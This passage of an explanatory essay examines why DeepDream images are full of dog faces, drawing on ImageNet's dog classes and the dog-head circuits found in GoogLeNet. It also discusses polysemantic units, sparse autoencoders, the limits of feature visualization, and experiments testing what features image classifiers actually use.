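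The 127-class network also learned many of the distinctions that its labels ignored. Huh and colleagues had it identify the original fine-grained classes by finding the most similar images, and its accuracy was only about 15 percent lower than that of a network trained on those classes. This weakens the discrimination argument, because a network apparently learns many of the features that separate similar classes without being trained to tell them apart. But accuracy doesn't measure how many units respond to dogs. A network with five dog units might be nearly as accurate as one with fifteen, yet could produce quite different DeepDream images.

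More recent work suggests that training with coarse labels does change how a network organizes images. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares an ordinary 1,000-class network with one trained on four broad classes. In a two-dimensional summary of the networks' activations for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the four broad classes overlapped in the ordinary network but occupied separate regions in the four-class one. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) makes a similar comparison on a small scale, merging CIFAR-10's dogs and cats into "animals" and its cars and trucks into "vehicles", but neither study counts the units that respond to dogs.

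Huh and colleagues also trained a network with no dog classes. They removed every ImageNet class that matched one of the 20 categories in the PASCAL contest, which include "dog", and were left with 771. Comparing this network with the 127-class one would be a good test of whether the dog faces come from the number of dog photographs or from the breed labels. The 771-class network should produce few dogs or none under either explanation. The 127-class network keeps every dog photograph but has no breed labels, so the number of photographs would be the better explanation if its DeepDream pictures were still full of dog faces, and the breed labels would be if the faces became rare. There seem to be no published DeepDream pictures from either network, or from any other network with its dog classes merged or removed.

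## Inside the network: dog detectors, and how far the pictures can be trusted

The count of fifteen dog units comes from AlexNet, and there seems to be no published count for each of GoogLeNet's layers. But researchers have studied many of GoogLeNet's units individually. Chris Olah, who helped write Google's first post about DeepDream, did much of this work with a team at OpenAI. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he estimates that they understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units quite well. They covered about 80 percent of the 1,056 units in the early layers, so they understood only about a quarter of the units in the later layers, where whole heads form.

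### From eyes to heads

GoogLeNet's main layers run from 3a, near the input, to 5b, near the output, and DeepDream's default layer, 4c, is in the middle. The parts of a dog appear gradually. Layer 3a has units for small circles and eyes, built from the curves that earlier layers detect. Layer 3b adds units for fur that parts like the hair on a person's head, and crude detectors for very small heads. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has pictures for all the units from 3a to 5b, including dog eyes in 4a, dogs on leashes in 4c and dog snouts in 4d. In 4e many units respond to particular species, and by 5b the pictures are mostly "nonsensical collages". In 4c, single units already respond to recognizable parts of animals, and their pictures are still fairly easy to read. The examples from that layer also include palm trees, wheels and houses.

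Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced how some of these units combine to detect a dog's head. The units form a circuit, their term for a group of connected units, that spans four layers. For three layers, the network has two mirrored chains of units, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Units in each chain inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast between the two directions. In the last layer, units connected to both chains by positive weights respond to a head facing either way. The units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck.

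Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this arrangement, because a network could have detected heads more crudely, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The circuit may help explain why DeepDream's dogs have faces with the parts in roughly the right places. To activate a head unit more strongly, the program has to change the pixels in a way that also activates the units feeding into it, and those units are sensitive to layout. But the network also has more direct connections from parts to heads, which may depend less on layout.

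### Parts that many classes share

Hertzmann argues that household objects have little in common visually. A unit in a middle layer is most useful if it helps with many classes, and a unit for the ribs of an umbrella would help with hardly anything except umbrellas. A unit for eyes could help with far more, because ImageNet-1k has 337 classes of vertebrates, nearly all with visible eyes. Of these, 218 are mammals, most of them with fur and a snout.

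The same reasoning fits the other things people found in the pictures. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* notes that DeepDream also makes vehicles and buildings. Vehicles share wheels and windows, and *Feature Visualization* reports many wheel detectors in layer 4c. Detectors for eyes and fur are probably also easy to activate. A dark round spot or a patch of fine streaks might be enough for a weak response, and most photographs contain plenty of both, while few contain anything like a saxophone.

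Shared parts such as eyes and fur explain why animals appear in the images better than they explain why so many are dogs, since cats, monkeys and bears have those parts too. The explanation for dogs also depends on the extra units that the network seems to develop because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. Olah and colleagues also link the breeds to GoogLeNet's large number of units for dog features, but they didn't test this.

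### The network or the viewer

Memo Akten argued that viewers project puppyslugs onto noise. One way to check is to test a unit with images other than the generated ones. Olah's example, unit 409 in layer 4b (4b:409), responds strongly to photographs of dogs' heads, but it might be responding only to the snout or to a particular kind of fur. The image Olah then generates through feature visualization combines snout, eyes and fur in the layout of a head, which suggests that the unit responds to the whole arrangement.

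When a unit responds to photographs, it is hard to tell which of several things that usually occur together it is detecting. A generated image contains mainly what raised the unit's activation, but a person still has to interpret it. Synthetic test images help with both problems. Olah and colleagues tested units that detect curves by drawing curves at many orientations and measuring the responses. They also worked out from the weights how the units detect curves, then set the weights by hand and got units that behaved much like the originals. For dogs' heads, they suggest rendering a three-dimensional model from different angles, but they admit that some of these tests take a lot of effort for complex units.

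The first interpretation of a picture is sometimes wrong. The simplest visualization of unit 143 in layer 4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. *Feature Visualization* reports that when the program had to produce several different pictures for the same unit, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the method for producing varied pictures can also add unrelated details, such as eyes.

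*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* tested viewers more systematically. Paid volunteers looked at sets of images generated for AlexNet's units and reported whether the images in each set had a concrete object in common. For the last convolutional layer, they said yes only 22 percent of the time, and only about 4 percent of the units got a yes from at least 80 percent of viewers. People therefore don't automatically find objects in this kind of picture, which counts against explaining the dogs by pareidolia alone. But even when viewers agree on an object, the unit may not be a detector for it. Everyone who saw the images for one unit reported an object, which they named as dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

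When Olah's team removed GoogLeNet's unit for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is the best evidence that the head units matter, and it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a picture.

### Units that respond to several things

Some units respond to several things that have no obvious feature in common, and researchers call them polysemantic. Unit 55 in layer 4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualizations show whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny bodywork.

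Layer 4c has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found no unit in the next layer that detects cars as cleanly. Instead, the network spreads information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so later layers can usually distinguish them by the overall pattern of activations.

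A count of "dog units" can therefore include units that also respond to other things. A car in a photograph might even activate some of these units, and DeepDream, run on that layer, might then add dogs to the car. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

The 2020 study that found supposed bus detectors unselective reached the same result for AlexNet's units. Of the 60 photographs that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the test set, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99 percent of the images above it showed something else. This figure makes the unit look less selective than it was, because only about one image in 580 showed a monarch, so even a modest share of the other images easily outnumbers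 the monarchs.

This scoring method particularly understates the selectivity of dog units, because the study compared AlexNet's units with individual ImageNet classes. A unit that responded perfectly to every dog's head would look unselective, because the images that activated it most strongly would come from dozens of breed classes.

One way to deal with mixed units is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet's early layers, split some mixed units into cleaner features, and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when they looked at single units.

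Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, did the same for layers 4a to 4e. The autoencoders had 16 times as many features as the layer had units, with 32 active at a time. In one circuit, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b feed a feature for animal faces in 4c, which feeds features in 4d for fluffy white dog fur and for dogs' legs. This circuit resembles the earlier head circuit but doesn't rely on single units having a single meaning. The general animal-face feature is in DeepDream's default layer, and the features specific to dogs are one layer later. Bozoukov gives only selected examples, so we can't tell from the paper what share of the features in each layer concern dogs.

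### How reliable is feature visualization?

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues challenged the whole approach. They first built a network with deliberately false visualizations by adding a small classifier to GoogLeNet. The classifier distinguished photographs from the artificial images that arise during feature visualization, and sent the two kinds of image down different paths. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

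Nobody tampered with the GoogLeNet behind DeepDream in this way, so a test on an unaltered network is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues generated an image for each output class and compared the activations it produced with those from real photographs. On their scale, two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The generated images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations from a generated image of a cat were no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than to those from a photograph of a pizza.

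This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such pictures to explain how a network processes photographs. It is less clear how far the problem applies to DeepDream. The test used images made for output classes, starting from noise, whereas DeepDream usually starts from a photograph and directly raises the activations of a middle layer. Units in that layer respond to the dog faces because the program changed the image until they did. Running the same comparison on DeepDream images could show whether the overall pattern of activations also resembles the pattern from a real dog.

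Geirhos and colleagues also proved a mathematical limit on feature visualization, which searches for the image that gives a unit its highest activation. Knowing a function's highest and lowest points reveals very little about its values elsewhere, and they show that this holds for neural networks in general. Without strong extra assumptions, no method is guaranteed to predict from these extremes even whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. A particular trained network may still be more predictable than this worst case. They recommend using the pictures to explore and form ideas, not to confirm them, and always combining the pictures with other evidence, such as real photographs.

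Researchers still use the method, often in altered forms. *SALVE* (2025) generates images for the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of for single units. Bozoukov also made such images for GoogLeNet's features, but found the ones from layers 4a to 4e very abstract and used photographs to interpret them. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed rules for keeping generated images natural can introduce their own biases, and proposes a replacement based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator. DeepDream's random shifts and multiple image sizes are rules of this kind.

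Real photographs can also mislead. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that looking at the images that most strongly activate a feature works only if the feature responds to a particular place in the image. Several recent methods therefore change a feature and observe the effect. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) pair each feature with example photographs, then alter the feature to test its influence. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) activates a feature while the network processes a blank white image and has a language model describe what appears to be there.

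### Data, use and ability

People have used pictures like DeepDream's to draw conclusions about what the training photographs contained, what a network uses to assign a label, and what it can recognize, but each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

The best-known example of a picture revealing something unexpected about a network comes from Google. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells from one of their networks, the images included muscular arms attached to the dumbbells. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The picture is good evidence that the network had learned to associate the two, and a good reason to check the training photographs. It doesn't establish that the network needs an arm to label a dumbbell correctly. Testing that would require showing it photographs of dumbbells without arms,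 such as ones lying on the floor.

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, took that further step with two similar dog breeds, the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute. They used a ResNet50, a later design than GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet to resist small malicious changes to images. They first looked for the six activation patterns that most supported each breed. The two sets looked nearly identical, with mostly noses, eyes, ears and fur. When they joined the image crops for the malamute into one picture, the model's top label was "Eskimo dog".

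They then looked for patterns that separated one breed from the other. Most of the husky patterns were still parts of the head, but the malamute patterns included dogs' feet on grass, grass alone, and what looked like the tops of human heads. To test the last pattern, they pasted a person into the corner of 60 photographs that the model had labelled as huskies. As a control, they pasted in a black patch instead.

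| | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Adding the person removed the husky label's lead, and covering part of the photograph doesn't explain the change. The person was cut from a photograph that the model had labelled as a malamute, so some other detail in the cut-out could have contributed. Herdt and Otero Baguer didn't run a similar test for grass. Still, the experiment is evidence about what the model uses, which a generated picture alone can't provide.

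A dream full of dog faces would probably not have revealed the role of people and grass, because the features that make something look like a dog can differ from those that distinguish two breeds. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) reports a similar difference, with one pattern mattering much more for telling beagles from English foxhounds than for recognizing beagles in general. A network can also tell some breeds apart partly by their surroundings, which complicates the idea that learning breeds produces mainly head detectors.

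Dogs in a DeepDream picture don't mean that GoogLeNet mistakes ordinary photographs for dogs. When it classifies a photograph of a cloud, it runs once, and later layers combine a faint response from a dog unit with all the other responses. DeepDream changes the photograph dozens of times to strengthen such responses. Once people can see dog faces in the altered photograph, labeling it as a dog would hardly be a mistake.

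GoogLeNet's accuracy also limits how often it could mistake other things for dogs. Geirhos and colleagues found that its first guess was right 69.1 percent of the time. About 88 percent of the test photographs belong to classes other than dogs. Even if every wrong first guess had been a dog label on one of those photographs, about 65 percent of the non-dog photographs would still have received no dog label. The real share must be much higher, since many mistakes are confusions between similar classes. GoogLeNet might still favour dog labels when a photograph is unclear. Running it on unaltered photographs without dogs and counting how often it gives a dog label would measure this.
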